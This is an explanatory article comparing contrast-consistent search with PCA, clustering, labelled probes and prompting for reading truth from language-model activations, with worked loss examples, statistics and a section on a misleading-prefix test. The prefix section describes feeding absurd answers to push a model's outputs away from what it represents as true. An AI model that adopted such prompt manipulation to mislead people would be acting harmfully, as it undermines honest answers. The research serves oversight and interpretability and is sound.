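# Contrast-consistent search compared with PCA, clustering, labelled probes and prompting

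## What is contrast-consistent search, and what is it compared with?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for reading yes-or-no answers from the internal activity of a language model without using any correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced it. A language model splits text into small units, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. CCS looks for a single direction in the space of these vectors that separates true answers from false ones.

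A language model's output is an unreliable guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human text can pick up human misconceptions, and one trained to write what people rate highly can produce errors that the raters miss. Researchers usually get around this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's activations without changing the model. But they normally train probes on correct answers, which they lack when questions are too hard for people to check. A method without labels doesn't need those answers. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, add that such a method also avoids assuming that the model's truth values agree with human ones.

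Burns and colleagues replace labels with a rule of logic: exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should sum to one. They argue that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to satisfy this constraint. However, simpler methods that share some parts of CCS but don't use the constraint perform nearly as well on the same activations.

### From a question to a pair of vectors

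Take the film review "I loved this movie." and the question whether its sentiment is positive or negative. CCS needs two versions of this text, one ending in the answer "positive" and the other in the answer "negative". Exactly one version is right, and the method gets no hint as to which. This is a contrast pair. Any two mutually exclusive answers will serve: "yes" and "no", "choice 1" and "choice 2", or two rival endings to a story. For a topic dataset with fourteen categories, Burns and colleagues drew a wrong category at random and set it against the right one. (That step does consult the label to build the pair, although the probe never sees it.)

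The model then processes each version separately, and the experimenter keeps the activation at the last token, by default from the last layer. φ(x⁺) is the activation for the version with the first answer, and φ(x⁻) is the activation for the version with the second.

These two vectors differ for two obvious reasons. One text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative", and one text is true while the other is false. Only the second difference is of interest, and the first can easily swamp it. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize. They compute the mean μ⁺ of all activations in the first group and the mean μ⁻ of all those in the second, and subtract each from its own group:

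φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

An idealised case shows why this helps. Suppose every activation is the sum of three parts: the content of the question, a trace of the answer word, and a vector v that is added if the text is true and subtracted if it is false. If half the texts in each group are true, the v terms cancel in the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes the trace of the answer word but keeps v. Subtracting one normalized activation in a pair from the other also removes the content of the question, leaving 2v or −2v. In real activations, any other difference within pairs that varies from question to question will remain too. The vector φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) is called the difference vector, and several of the baselines use only this vector.

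Most studies also rescale the activations, but in different ways. Burns and colleagues describe dividing each group by a single number based on the average length of its vectors. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, divide each dimension by its own standard deviation. According to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, the first published code did not scale the vectors as Burns and colleagues describe, and it normalized before splitting the data into training and test sets. Burns and colleagues regard scaling as less essential than subtracting the mean. According to the bug list, however, variance normalization matters a lot once training includes even slight regularization, a penalty on large weights. So two studies that both compare "CCS and PCA" may have applied the methods to somewhat different vectors.

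### The probe and its loss

The CCS probe turns a normalized activation into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ holds one weight per dimension and fixes the direction, b is a single number called the bias, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities of the two versions. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two terms:

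consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

CCS adds the consistency loss and the confidence loss for each contrast pair, then averages over all pairs. Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 to the "yes" version of a question and p⁻ = 0.2 to the "no" version. These sum to 1.1, which is 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller of the two is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the pair's total loss is 0.05. For the final answer, CCS averages its two estimates of "yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

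A probe that gives the same output for every input can bring either loss term, taken alone, to zero. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless, and its confidence loss is 0.25 per pair. A probe that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss, but its consistency loss is 1. The constant output with the lowest total loss is 0.4, which gives 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, uses this 0.20 as a benchmark, since a probe with a higher loss does worse on its own objective than one that ignores its input.

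The best constant is 0.4, and not also 0.6, because the formula lowers the loss for probabilities near 0 but not for those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry by taking the minimum over four numbers: p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Under their version, the pair in the example has a confidence loss of 0.01 and a total loss of 0.02. Schouten and Bloem adopt the same correction and drop the bias b. Without b, the consistency loss is zero when the two activations project onto θ at equal distances on opposite sides of zero.

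The confidence loss seems to do more than stop the probe from always outputting 0.5, which is the purpose Burns and colleagues give for it. Schouten and Bloem removed the term and prevented the constant solution in other ways, by forcing θ to have length one and discarding directions in which the data do not vary. Accuracy still fell sharply on datasets where the full method does well.

Because no formula gives the best θ and b directly, Burns and colleagues start from a random θ and improve it by gradient descent, taking many small steps that each lower the loss. Different starting points can lead to different probes, so they run the search ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. Farquhar and colleagues instead report all 50 of their random starts because they want to know how robust the method is.

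The averaging step has a consequence that is easy to miss. The final answer exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The sigmoid preserves order and b is the same on both sides, so this happens exactly when

θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

The sign of the difference vector's projection onto θ determines a trained CCS probe's yes-or-no answer. The sigmoid and the bias affect which θ training produces, but have no further effect on the answer.

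### Which side is "true"?

The loss does not distinguish true from false. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05 and gives an answer of 0.85. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss the same but changes the answer to 0.15. Training therefore separates the questions into two groups, and somebody has to decide which group to call "yes", a decision called the sign choice.

Burns and colleagues try both ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the probe's outputs on the test set and report the higher accuracy. As Roger points out, this takes one bit of information from the test labels, and it lets even an untrained probe score above 50%. Farquhar and colleagues call this step "truth-disambiguation" and also apply it to their other unsupervised methods, which need it because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and clusters come unlabelled.

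In principle, the probe's "true" and "false" groups can be identified without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups. One must be true and the other false, so the compound statement that both hold must be false. The group to which the probe assigns the compound is therefore the "false" group. Burns and colleagues describe this idea in an appendix but do not use it for their scores. It depends on the model handling conjunctions and on the probe working for compound sentences, which may look unlike its training data. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang took up conjunctive logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. Most comparisons still use the test labels to decide which group is "true".

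### The baselines

The simplest trained alternative is the top principal component (TPC). Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. TPC applies it to the difference vectors, choosing the unit vector w that gives their projections the largest variance. It then chooses an answer based on whether a difference vector's projection is above or below zero. The computation uses no probabilities and no rule about negation, and the data alone determine the result, apart from its arbitrary sign. Burns and colleagues call the method CRC (TPC), where CRC stands for contrastive representation clustering, but many later authors call it PCA.

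Variance depends on scale, however. One can stretch a direction inside a network and shrink it again in the next layer without changing the network's behaviour, and yet the stretched direction may become the top component. Burns and colleagues designed a second baseline, bimodal salience search (BSS), to avoid this. It looks for a direction along which the difference vectors form two tight groups, by minimising a ratio:

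(variance of the projections below zero + variance of the projections at or above zero) / variance of all projections

Four projections at −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 give a ratio of about 0.02. Spacing them evenly, at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, raises the ratio to 0.4. Multiplying all the projections by ten changes neither ratio. However, BSS, like CCS, has to search step by step from random starting directions; Burns and colleagues try 20 and keep the best. *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (Emmons, 2023) refers to BSS as LDA, after linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that has a similar objective but, unlike BSS, needs labels.

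Farquhar and colleagues include k-means, which was not among the original baselines. K-means starts with two randomly placed centres among the difference vectors. It assigns each vector to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The boundary between the two centres is a flat plane, so k-means also produces a linear classifier, although it doesn't explicitly search for a direction.

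Logistic regression serves as the ceiling in the comparison. Like CCS, it is a linear probe with a sigmoid, but it trains on correct labels. Its input is the two normalized activations joined end to end, so it has twice as many weights as a CCS probe. Roger gives an activation length of 4,096 for GPT-J, one of the models in the original study, so the labelled probe has more than 8,000 weights. Burns and colleagues had at most 600 training questions per dataset, each in several phrasings. The ceiling is only approximate because, with so many weights and so few questions, a labelled probe can fit chance patterns in the training set and may not find the best possible direction.

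Roger introduced the random probe as a floor for the comparison. It uses the random weights from which a CCS probe would start, without training them. It still receives normalized contrast pairs and benefits from the sign choice, so its score shows how much data preparation and the scoring rule contribute without any learning. A coin flip cannot show this.

Zero-shot prompting uses the model's output rather than its activations. The experimenter asks the question without worked examples and takes the answer with the higher probability, averaged over the answer's tokens. Models often favour one answer word regardless of the question. To correct for this, calibrated zero-shot prompting predicts the first answer only if its score beats the second's by a margin γ, which is set so that each answer is predicted half the time. This requires no individual labels, but it assumes that the two answers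 are equally common, which Burns and colleagues had ensured by balancing their datasets. Two of their six models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, are not well suited to this kind of prompting. For these, the researchers first trained the model further on a labelled inference dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and used the resulting prediction as the answer.

Some close relatives of CCS don't use a random start. Schouten and Bloem look for a direction along which the sum of the two normalized activations varies little relative to the activations themselves. One of their variants compares the two variances by their difference, and the other by their ratio. Both are eigenvalue problems, a standard type of matrix calculation with an exact solution.

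*How well do truth probes generalise?* sorts probing methods by whether they use labels and whether they use grouped data such as contrast pairs. The table below also shows whether each method uses model outputs and whether it has a random start. The second column refers only to training; CCS, TPC, BSS, k-means and the random probe still need the sign choice.

| Method | Correct labels | Contrast-pair activations | Model outputs | Random start |
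|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| TPC | No | Yes | No | No |
| BSS | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| K-means | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random probe | No | Yes | No | Yes (nothing else) |
| Zero-shot prompting | No | No | Yes | No |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | No | Yes | No |

Some software adds a little randomness even to methods marked "No" in the table. For example, Farquhar and colleagues use a randomized routine for PCA and shuffle the data for logistic regression.

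### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of questions a method answers correctly, and it depends on the threshold above which a score counts as "yes". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question whose answer is "yes" gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question whose answer is "no". A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose a probe scores two "no" questions at 0.6 and 0.7 and two "yes" questions at 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy is 50%, because all four scores count as "yes". Its AUROC is still 1, because its direction ranks both "yes" questions above both "no" questions, and a threshold of 0.75 would raise its accuracy to 100%.

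CCS has a bias term, while TPC and BSS do not. Emmons suspects that this bias, rather than the consistency loss, might account for CCS's small lead over them, and he would like to see AUROC for all methods. The bias cannot have helped by moving the decision threshold, because it cancels when CCS averages its two probabilities. At most, it helped training find a better θ. AUROC would still be useful, because any method that uses zero as its threshold can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to its direction when the two groups differ in size. Zero is the mean of the difference vectors, and it lies midway between the groups only if they are about equally large.

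### Two ingredients

Emmons stresses that CCS has two separable parts. The first is the preparation, which consists of building contrast pairs and normalizing each group. The second is the objective, which is to find a direction whose probabilities are consistent and confident. Emmons reports that when other researchers explained to him why CCS works, they repeatedly cited the objective and almost never mentioned the pairs.

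All the probes in the table share the preparation, but only CCS uses the objective. TPC, BSS and the random probe also share its decision rule, the sign of a projection of the difference vector, so they differ from CCS only in how they get the direction θ. If CCS beats TPC, the improvement comes from how it chooses θ. Beating the random probe shows only that some training is better than none, and TPC might beat it too. A win over zero-shot prompting is harder to interpret, because prompting uses neither the pairs' activations nor the objective, and the whole advantage could come from the pairs.

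## How close did PCA and clustering come in the original paper?

In the scores Burns and colleagues published, the top principal component (TPC) came within two percentage points of CCS on average, and bimodal salience search (BSS) came within one and a half. They fitted each method separately for every model and dataset, using all phrasings of the training questions together, and tested it on the held-out 40% of questions. Each score below is an average over ten datasets and about nine phrasings per dataset, and chance is 50%. The datasets cover film and product reviews, news topics, textual inference, story endings, yes-or-no questions and common sense.

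| Model | CCS | BSS | TPC | CCS minus TPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | −2.5 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.7 | 59.9 | 1.8 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 66.7 | 4.8 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 69.8 | 69.2 | 2.0 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 58.9 | 18.7 |
| Mean with T0 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 4.8 |

Burns and colleagues report the mean of five. The mean with T0 and the last column are simple arithmetic on their figures.

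Both baselines beat CCS on RoBERTa, TPC by 2.5 points. CCS leads TPC by about two points on DeBERTa and GPT-J. Most of its average advantage comes from T5 and UnifiedQA; across the other three models in the five-model mean, its lead over TPC averages only 0.4 points.

The three models on which TPC does worst relative to CCS (T5, UnifiedQA and T0) are all encoder-decoder models. In these models, one part of the network (the encoder) reads the input and another (the decoder) writes the output, and an experimenter can take activations from either. Burns and colleagues tried CCS on both and kept the part where the CCS loss was generally lower, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0. This requires no labels, so it's a legitimate step for CCS, but it means that TPC and BSS were apparently tested on activations chosen to suit the CCS objective. The choice made little difference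 to CCS on UnifiedQA, where it scored 81.0% with the decoder and 82.1% with the encoder. A fairer comparison would also select activations separately for each baseline.

CCS has a clearer advantage in how little its accuracy varies between phrasings of the same questions. Burns and colleagues measured this variation for each model and dataset, and the standard deviation averages 3.2 points for CCS, 4.3 for BSS and 4.7 for TPC. CCS varies less than TPC on all six models and less than BSS on all but UnifiedQA. The standard deviations are in brackets after the accuracies in the original table. They measure sensitivity to wording and are not margins of error, though a reader could easily take them that way. A method can be sensitive to wording while its average over many datasets is quite precise.

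### What happens with T0

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of their averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. That training inflates T0's zero-shot score, which would make a comparison between CCS and prompting unfair. It is a weaker reason to exclude T0 when comparing CCS with TPC, because both methods use the same T0 activations and could both benefit from whatever T0 learned from the test questions.

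Including T0 raises CCS's lead over TPC from 2.0 to 4.8 points, while its lead over BSS hardly changes, from 1.4 to 1.3. Excluding T0 therefore makes TPC look better. The two-point gap doesn't prove that PCA is just as good as CCS, because it leaves out PCA's worst case.

TPC's score of 58.9% on T0 also varies more between phrasings, with a standard deviation of 13.0 points against 3.3 for CCS. TPC seems to do reasonably well with some phrasings and badly with others, as one would expect if the direction of greatest variance sometimes follows something other than the correct answer. But BSS, which has no rule about negation, scores 76.7% on the same activations, less than a point behind CCS. The T0 results therefore show that variance alone can be a poor guide, but not that finding the right direction takes a logical constraint, because looking for two tight groups works nearly as well.

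### Two versions of the table

Versions of the paper give different figures for the baselines. Emmons also quotes the figures above in his May 2023 post. Another version gives means of 70.2 for BSS and 70.1 for TPC, with CCS unchanged at 71.2, which narrows the gap between CCS and TPC from 2.0 points to 1.1. In that version, TPC scores 65.7 on RoBERTa, 68.3 on T5, 78.8 on UnifiedQA and 65.3 on T0. With T0 included, the means become about 72.3 for CCS, 71.6 for BSS and 69.3 for TPC.

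The baseline scores may differ between the two versions because the researchers changed how they rescaled the activations. The version with the lower baseline scores describes dividing every dimension by its own standard deviation, whereas the paper elsewhere describes dividing each whole group by a single number. PCA depends on scale, so this could easily shift TPC by a point. But CCS trains on the same rescaled activations, so one would expect its scores to change at least slightly too, and they are identical in both versions. The researchers may have rerun only the baselines.

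The ranking of the means is the same in both versions of the paper. But the disputed gap is only one or two points, and one baseline differs by 0.9 points between the versions, which is a good reason not to read much into fractions of a point.

### Emmons's argument

Burns and colleagues included TPC and BSS mainly to show that truth is a salient feature of the activations, meaning one that is easy to find, rather than as rivals to CCS. They reasoned that a generic method should pick up truth because it should be the main difference left within a normalized pair. They concluded that representations of truth often lie in a high-variance direction of the difference vectors, and that true and false examples often form clear clusters there. They also trained CCS on very little data and found that it could sometimes do well with a single contrast pair, although results varied a lot between datasets.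 They suggested that the salience of truth may explain why CCS works without labels.

Emmons uses the same numbers to argue that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the performance and that good results don't require the new loss. Keeping the contrast pairs but replacing the CCS objective with PCA lowers accuracy from 71.2% to 69.2%, which is 97% of the original figure. Replacing it with BSS lowers accuracy to 69.8%, or 98%. He also quotes the researchers' own remark about the top principal component and says that, if he understands it correctly, it supports his argument.

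Emmons supports the argument with a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues of word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector of numbers. They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and ran PCA on the ten differences. The first component explained most of the variance, and projecting other words onto the difference between "she" and "he" sorted them by gender. Choosing the right pairs was enough, without a special loss for gender. Emmons has some doubts about this evidence, because ten pairs is a small set and the best-known figure shows a selection of words with no explanation of how the researchers chose them.

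He advises people who want to build on CCS to start with PCA on the difference vectors. PCA is simpler, researchers have long experience with it, and it can easily give several directions at once if one keeps the top two or three components instead of just the first. He also thinks that machine learning researchers undervalue contributions like contrast pairs compared with new loss functions, even though such details often decide whether a method works.

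The comparison holds the pairs fixed and changes the objective, so it shows that the CCS objective adds little once the pairs are in place. But showing that the pairs are responsible for the accuracy would also require removing them, for example by running PCA on activations from the questions alone, and this table contains no such test. Burns and colleagues do say that CCS does not work at all unless one first subtracts each group's mean. That fits Emmons's view, but it concerns normalization rather than pairing. The table directly supports only the narrower claim that PCA could replace the CCS loss with a small drop in average accuracy.

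### 97% of what?

The percentages also make the methods look closer than they are. Random guessing on these balanced datasets gets 50% accuracy, which is already 70% of CCS's 71.2%.

Comparing only the accuracy above chance makes more sense. CCS scores 21.2 points above chance, TPC 19.2 and BSS 19.8, so TPC achieves about 91% of CCS's gain and BSS about 93%. With the higher baseline scores from the other version of the paper, both achieve about 95%. If T0 is included, TPC's share falls to about 79% on the figures that Emmons quotes.

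The floor should be slightly above 50%, because choosing the sign lifts a useless direction a little above chance. Raising the floor lowers both baselines' shares of CCS's gain further, because it subtracts the same amount from their smaller gains as from CCS's. The 97% and 98% figures are correct as ratios of accuracy, but roughly nine-tenths better describes how much of the improvement remains without the CCS loss.

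### Is the gap larger than noise?

Burns and colleagues provide a rough way to check. Nine of their datasets contribute 400 test questions each and the smaller COPA dataset contributes 200, for a total of 3,800. A share estimated from 3,800 independent questions has a standard error of at most

1/(2√3800) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

The original paper calls this an upper bound because the calculation counts each question only once, although the results are averaged over several phrasings and models. That averaging should cancel out some of the noise.

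They then apply a Wald test, a standard test that compares a difference with its standard error. The formula they print divides the difference by the square of the standard error, which must be a slip, since the usual statistic squares both:

W = (difference / standard error)²

With the usual formula, CCS's four-point lead over calibrated prompting gives W = 25, which chance alone would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. This agrees with the significance level the paper states for its main claims. The paper lists several comparisons that meet that level, but not CCS's lead over TPC or BSS.

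The same calculation for CCS against TPC gives W of about 6.3, or a p-value of roughly 0.01. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were equally accurate. For BSS the p-value is about 0.08. In the other version of the table, where TPC trails CCS by 1.1 points, the p-value for TPC is about 0.17. So on the paper's own test, the evidence that CCS beats TPC is fairly good in one version of the table and weak in the other.

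However, this test treats the baseline's accuracy as exact, although TPC's score has sampling error too. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would rise to about 1.1 points, and neither the 2.0-point nor the 1.1-point gap would reach the usual threshold of about two standard errors.

But the two results are surely not independent, because both methods answer the same questions. The standard error of the difference therefore depends on how often one method is right where the other is wrong. If this happens on 10% of the questions, the standard error is only about 0.5 points, so even a 1.1-point gap would be about two standard errors from zero. If the methods disagree more often, the gap is harder to tell from noise. Averages don't show how often the methods disagree, so settling this would require their answers to individual questions.

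These calculations estimate whether CCS would keep its lead on new questions from the same datasets with the same models. They ignore the large variation in the lead between models. CCS's lead over TPC ranges from −2.5 points on RoBERTa to 4.8 on T5. If the five models are treated as a random sample, which they are not, the average lead of 2.0 points has a standard error of about 1.25 and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 5.5. For CCS's lead over BSS, the interval is about −0.2 to 2.9. The bound also leaves out the randomness of training, since CCS and BSS both start their search from random directions.

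CCS was probably a little more accurate than TPC on these models and datasets. We can't tell from this table whether it would also be more accurate on another five models.

### Could a bias term explain the difference?

Emmons suspects that CCS outperforms TPC and BSS because of its bias term. If he is right, TPC and BSS find an equally good direction but set the threshold along it in the wrong place. He suggests reporting AUROC and also setting the baselines' thresholds without labels, by finding two clusters in the projections. This could be done with k-means or with a Gaussian mixture, which fits two bell curves to the data.

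This is a sensible test, but a better threshold would probably have improved the baselines only slightly on the original data. CCS itself uses a threshold of zero, since its bias cancels in the final answer, and with balanced datasets zero should be close to the best threshold.

A gap can appear even without a bias term. Schouten and Bloem compared TPC with their bias-free version of CCS on Llama-2-7b. When they read the activation at the answer word, the two methods scored almost the same on most of their nine datasets. When they read it at the full stop after the answer, TPC dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS's median score was between 92% and 98%. They think TPC probably found a direction that had high variance overall. If so, the direction itself was wrong, and moving the threshold is unlikely to fix that.

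### The misleading prefix

A better objective may improve accuracy more when a model's output is unreliable than it does on ordinary questions. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that stays accurate in such cases, so they tried to make the output unreliable by putting a series of absurd answers before each question. One names Abraham Lincoln as the president of the United States in 1955, and another gives 42 as the square root of a banana. They intended the model to imitate the bad answers even if it "knew" better.

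Most of the models coped well, but UnifiedQA did not. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points. The three unsupervised probes responded differently from each other:

| UnifiedQA | Without prefix | With prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 82.1 | 83.8 | +1.7 |
| BSS | 79.3 | 83.1 | +3.8 |
| TPC | 78.3 | 76.0 | −2.3 |

The other version of the paper shows the same pattern, with BSS rising from 80.0 to 83.4 and TPC falling from 78.8 to 76.7. With the prefix, CCS's lead over TPC grows from 3.8 to 7.8 points, while its lead over BSS shrinks to less than one point. As with T0, something seems to go wrong with the direction of greatest variance, and BSS avoids the problem without using the rule about negation.

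The other models differ from UnifiedQA, where the prefix did most damage to prompting, so BSS is not generally the more robust baseline. On T5, the prefix lowers BSS from 69.7% to 65.2% but raises TPC from 66.7% to 68.1%. On DeBERTa with the prefix, TPC scores 77.0% and beats CCS's 75.4%. Averaged over the five models, BSS falls from 69.8% to 68.6% with the prefix, while CCS stays at 71.2% and TPC at 69.2%, so the average gap between CCS and PCA does not change.

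CCS's robustness also depends on which activations it uses. On UnifiedQA it holds up with encoder activations, but with decoder activations its accuracy drops from 81.0% to 73.5%, close to the zero-shot score with the prefix. The objective, questions and model are the same in both cases. The choice between encoder and decoder matters more here than the choice between CCS and BSS.

The prefix may not test resistance to falsehood. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so UnifiedQA may do worse simply because the added text is unlike what it usually sees.

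### Why some readers were disappointed

PCA is simpler than CCS and nearly as accurate, which is good news for anyone who only wants accurate answers. But a reader who later reviewed Emmons's post explained that CCS had also seemed to offer a way to specify a human concept precisely, by writing down the properties the concept must have, turning them into a loss, and training to find the matching direction. The reader compared this to defining something by axioms, and to a style of software testing in which programmers check general rules instead of individual examples. Most of the reader's hope for CCS lay in using such properties to get robust measures of what a model represents as true, and the PCA scores dampened that hope more than other criticisms did.

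The disappointment is reasonable, but the table supports only a limited version of it. On most of these datasets, the direction that separates right from wrong answers already has high variance, so a cruder method finds it and a loss that describes the concept has little to add. We would learn more from cases where a method could pick up several features and the one with the highest variance is the wrong one. T0 comes closest to this, and CCS beats TPC by a wide margin there. But BSS beats TPC by almost as much, which weakens the case for specifying concepts by their logic.

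The same reader was also unsure what to make of the close similarity in structure between PCA and the CCS loss, and suggested that a specially designed loss might matter more for concepts that don't look like confident, consistent answers.

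## Why do such different methods pick out similar directions?

PCA on the difference vectors does not impose a rule about negation, but the variance it maximises contains something close to both terms of the CCS loss. Emmons makes this point in his post comparing the accuracies and credits the derivation to Nora Belrose.

### What the variance of a difference contains

Choose any direction, and let X and Y be the projections onto it of the two normalized activations in a contrast pair. TPC looks for the direction that maximises the variance of X − Y, which expands as follows:

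Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Normalization has already subtracted each group's mean, so X and Y both average zero. With E for the average over all pairs, this leaves:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when projections lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term raises the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Belrose and colleagues later based a new probe, VINC-S, on this decomposition. In their 2024 post for the research group EleutherAI, they also say the negative covariance term encourages negation consistency.

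CCS favours directions where X + Y is close to zero, and the average of (X + Y)² is E[X²] + E[Y²] + 2E[XY]. If two directions have the same E[X²] + E[Y²], the one with the larger variance of X − Y has the lower E[XY], and so the smaller average (X + Y)². PCA and the consistency requirement can therefore rank two directions differently only when their E[X²] + E[Y²] differs.

But PCA depends heavily on the size of the projections. Suppose X and Y each have a mean square of s². The variance of X − Y is 4s² if they are always opposite, 2s² if they are unrelated and 0 if they are always equal. So perfect consistency only doubles the variance compared with no relation, while doubling the projections quadruples it. A direction along which the two texts' projections are unrelated has a higher variance than a perfectly consistent one if its projections are more than about 1.4 times as large.

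### An example with two features

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first is +a for a true text and −a for a false one. The second is +b for one text in each pair and −b for the other, depending on something unrelated to the answer, such as whether a story ending is happy or sad.

If a = 1 and b = 2, the difference vectors are (±2, ±4), with a variance of 4 along the truth coordinate and 16 along the other. So PCA picks the unrelated feature and gets 50% of the answers right.

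A CCS probe with a weight of 3 on truth and 0 on the other coordinate gives the true text a probability of 0.953 and the false text 0.047. These sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and the confidence loss is 0.047², or about 0.002. Moving the weight of 3 to the unrelated coordinate gives projections of ±6 and a loss of about 0.000006. But a weight of 6 on truth would give the same loss. As the weights grow, the loss approaches zero along either coordinate.

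Which feature the probe learns depends on its starting weights. In a probe with no bias and starting weights u and v, truth contributes ±u to the projection, the other feature contributes ±2v, and the larger contribution decides the answer. The probe is least confident on pairs where the two contributions partly cancel. Gradient descent increases confidence most on these pairs, by shrinking the smaller contribution and enlarging the larger one, so with small steps the probe never switches features. For example, a probe that starts at (1, 0.2) learns truth, while one that starts at (0.5, 0.5) learns the unrelated feature. If all starting directions are equally likely, about 30% of runs learn truth.

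The length of training matters because CCS trains from ten starts and keeps the run with the lowest loss. After the same number of steps, a run that follows the larger feature will usually have a lower loss. At least one of the ten runs will almost certainly follow that feature, so CCS will usually choose it, as PCA would. But with very long training, all the losses come so close to zero that small details of the optimization determine which is lowest. When Farquhar and colleagues added distractor features and kept every run, the runs sometimes split between the two features.

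### Scale, the bias and the sigmoid

Multiplying the truth coordinate by three makes a = 3, and PCA switches to truth because truth's variance is now 36, compared with 16 for the other feature. CCS can cancel the change by dividing its weight on that coordinate by three, so the lowest loss it can reach stays the same. The rescaling still affects its search, and about 63% of random starts now lead to truth. BSS scores the two features equally at either scale, because both form two perfectly tight groups.

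The bias probably doesn't contribute much, since Schouten and Bloem get accurate probes without one. In the example, any nonzero bias stops the two probabilities from summing to one, but the original confidence loss still pulls the bias below zero because it is asymmetric.

The sigmoid makes a larger difference because it flattens out far from zero, so extreme projections gain little, whereas PCA squares them. Suppose that along one direction all 100 pairs have a difference of +2 or −2, while along another 98 pairs have no difference and the other two have differences of +20 and −20. The mean square is 4 along the first direction and 8 along the second, so PCA picks the second. CCS would strongly favour the first, because along the second it would have to give both texts a probability of 0.5 in 98 of the pairs.

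### Consistency relative to size

Schouten and Bloem show that the confidence loss draws CCS towards high-variance directions. On five datasets where CCS works well, probes trained with only the confidence loss had accuracies between 81% and 100%, compared with 87% to 100% for the full method and 60% to 70% for probes trained with only the consistency loss. On film reviews, the confidence-only probes had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The consistency-only probes lay almost entirely outside the top few components.

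Consistency must be combined with the confidence loss because any direction along which the activations barely vary gives probabilities near 0.5, which are trivially consistent. Schouten and Bloem conclude that X + Y should be small relative to X and Y, a condition they call relative contrast consistency. The confidence loss only approximates this condition, and it favours high-variance directions even when the feature of interest has low variance.

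They therefore replace the CCS loss with two objectives that measure relative consistency directly. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) compares the two sizes by subtraction:

E[(X + Y)²] − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = 2E[XY]

DRC chooses the unit-length direction that makes this as negative as possible. Schouten and Bloem note that its objective is the TPC objective without the variance terms. Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides the first size by the second. The ratio is 0 if the two texts always have opposite projections, 1 if their projections are uncorrelated and 2 if they are equal.

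Both objectives lead to eigenproblems. For each pair, DRC multiplies every coordinate of one activation by every coordinate of the other to form a matrix, then sums these matrices and their transposes. An eigenvector is a direction that the resulting matrix scales or flips without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor, which is negative for a flip. DRC's solution is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue.

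Adding a third direction, noise, to the earlier example shows how the objectives differ. Each text projects to +2 or −2 along this direction, independently of its partner. Higher scores are better for TPC, while lower scores are better for the other methods. The last column uses the symmetric version of the CCS loss.

| Direction | TPC: variance of X − Y | DRC: E[XY] | RRC: ratio | CCS loss at weight 3 |
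|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (±1, opposite) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Unrelated feature (±2, opposite) | 16 | −4 | 0 | 0.000006 |
| Noise (±2, independent) | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.495 |

TPC ranks the noise above truth, while the other three methods rank the noise last. But none of the four ranks truth above the unrelated feature. DRC ranks the unrelated feature higher because it is larger, and RRC ranks the two equally.

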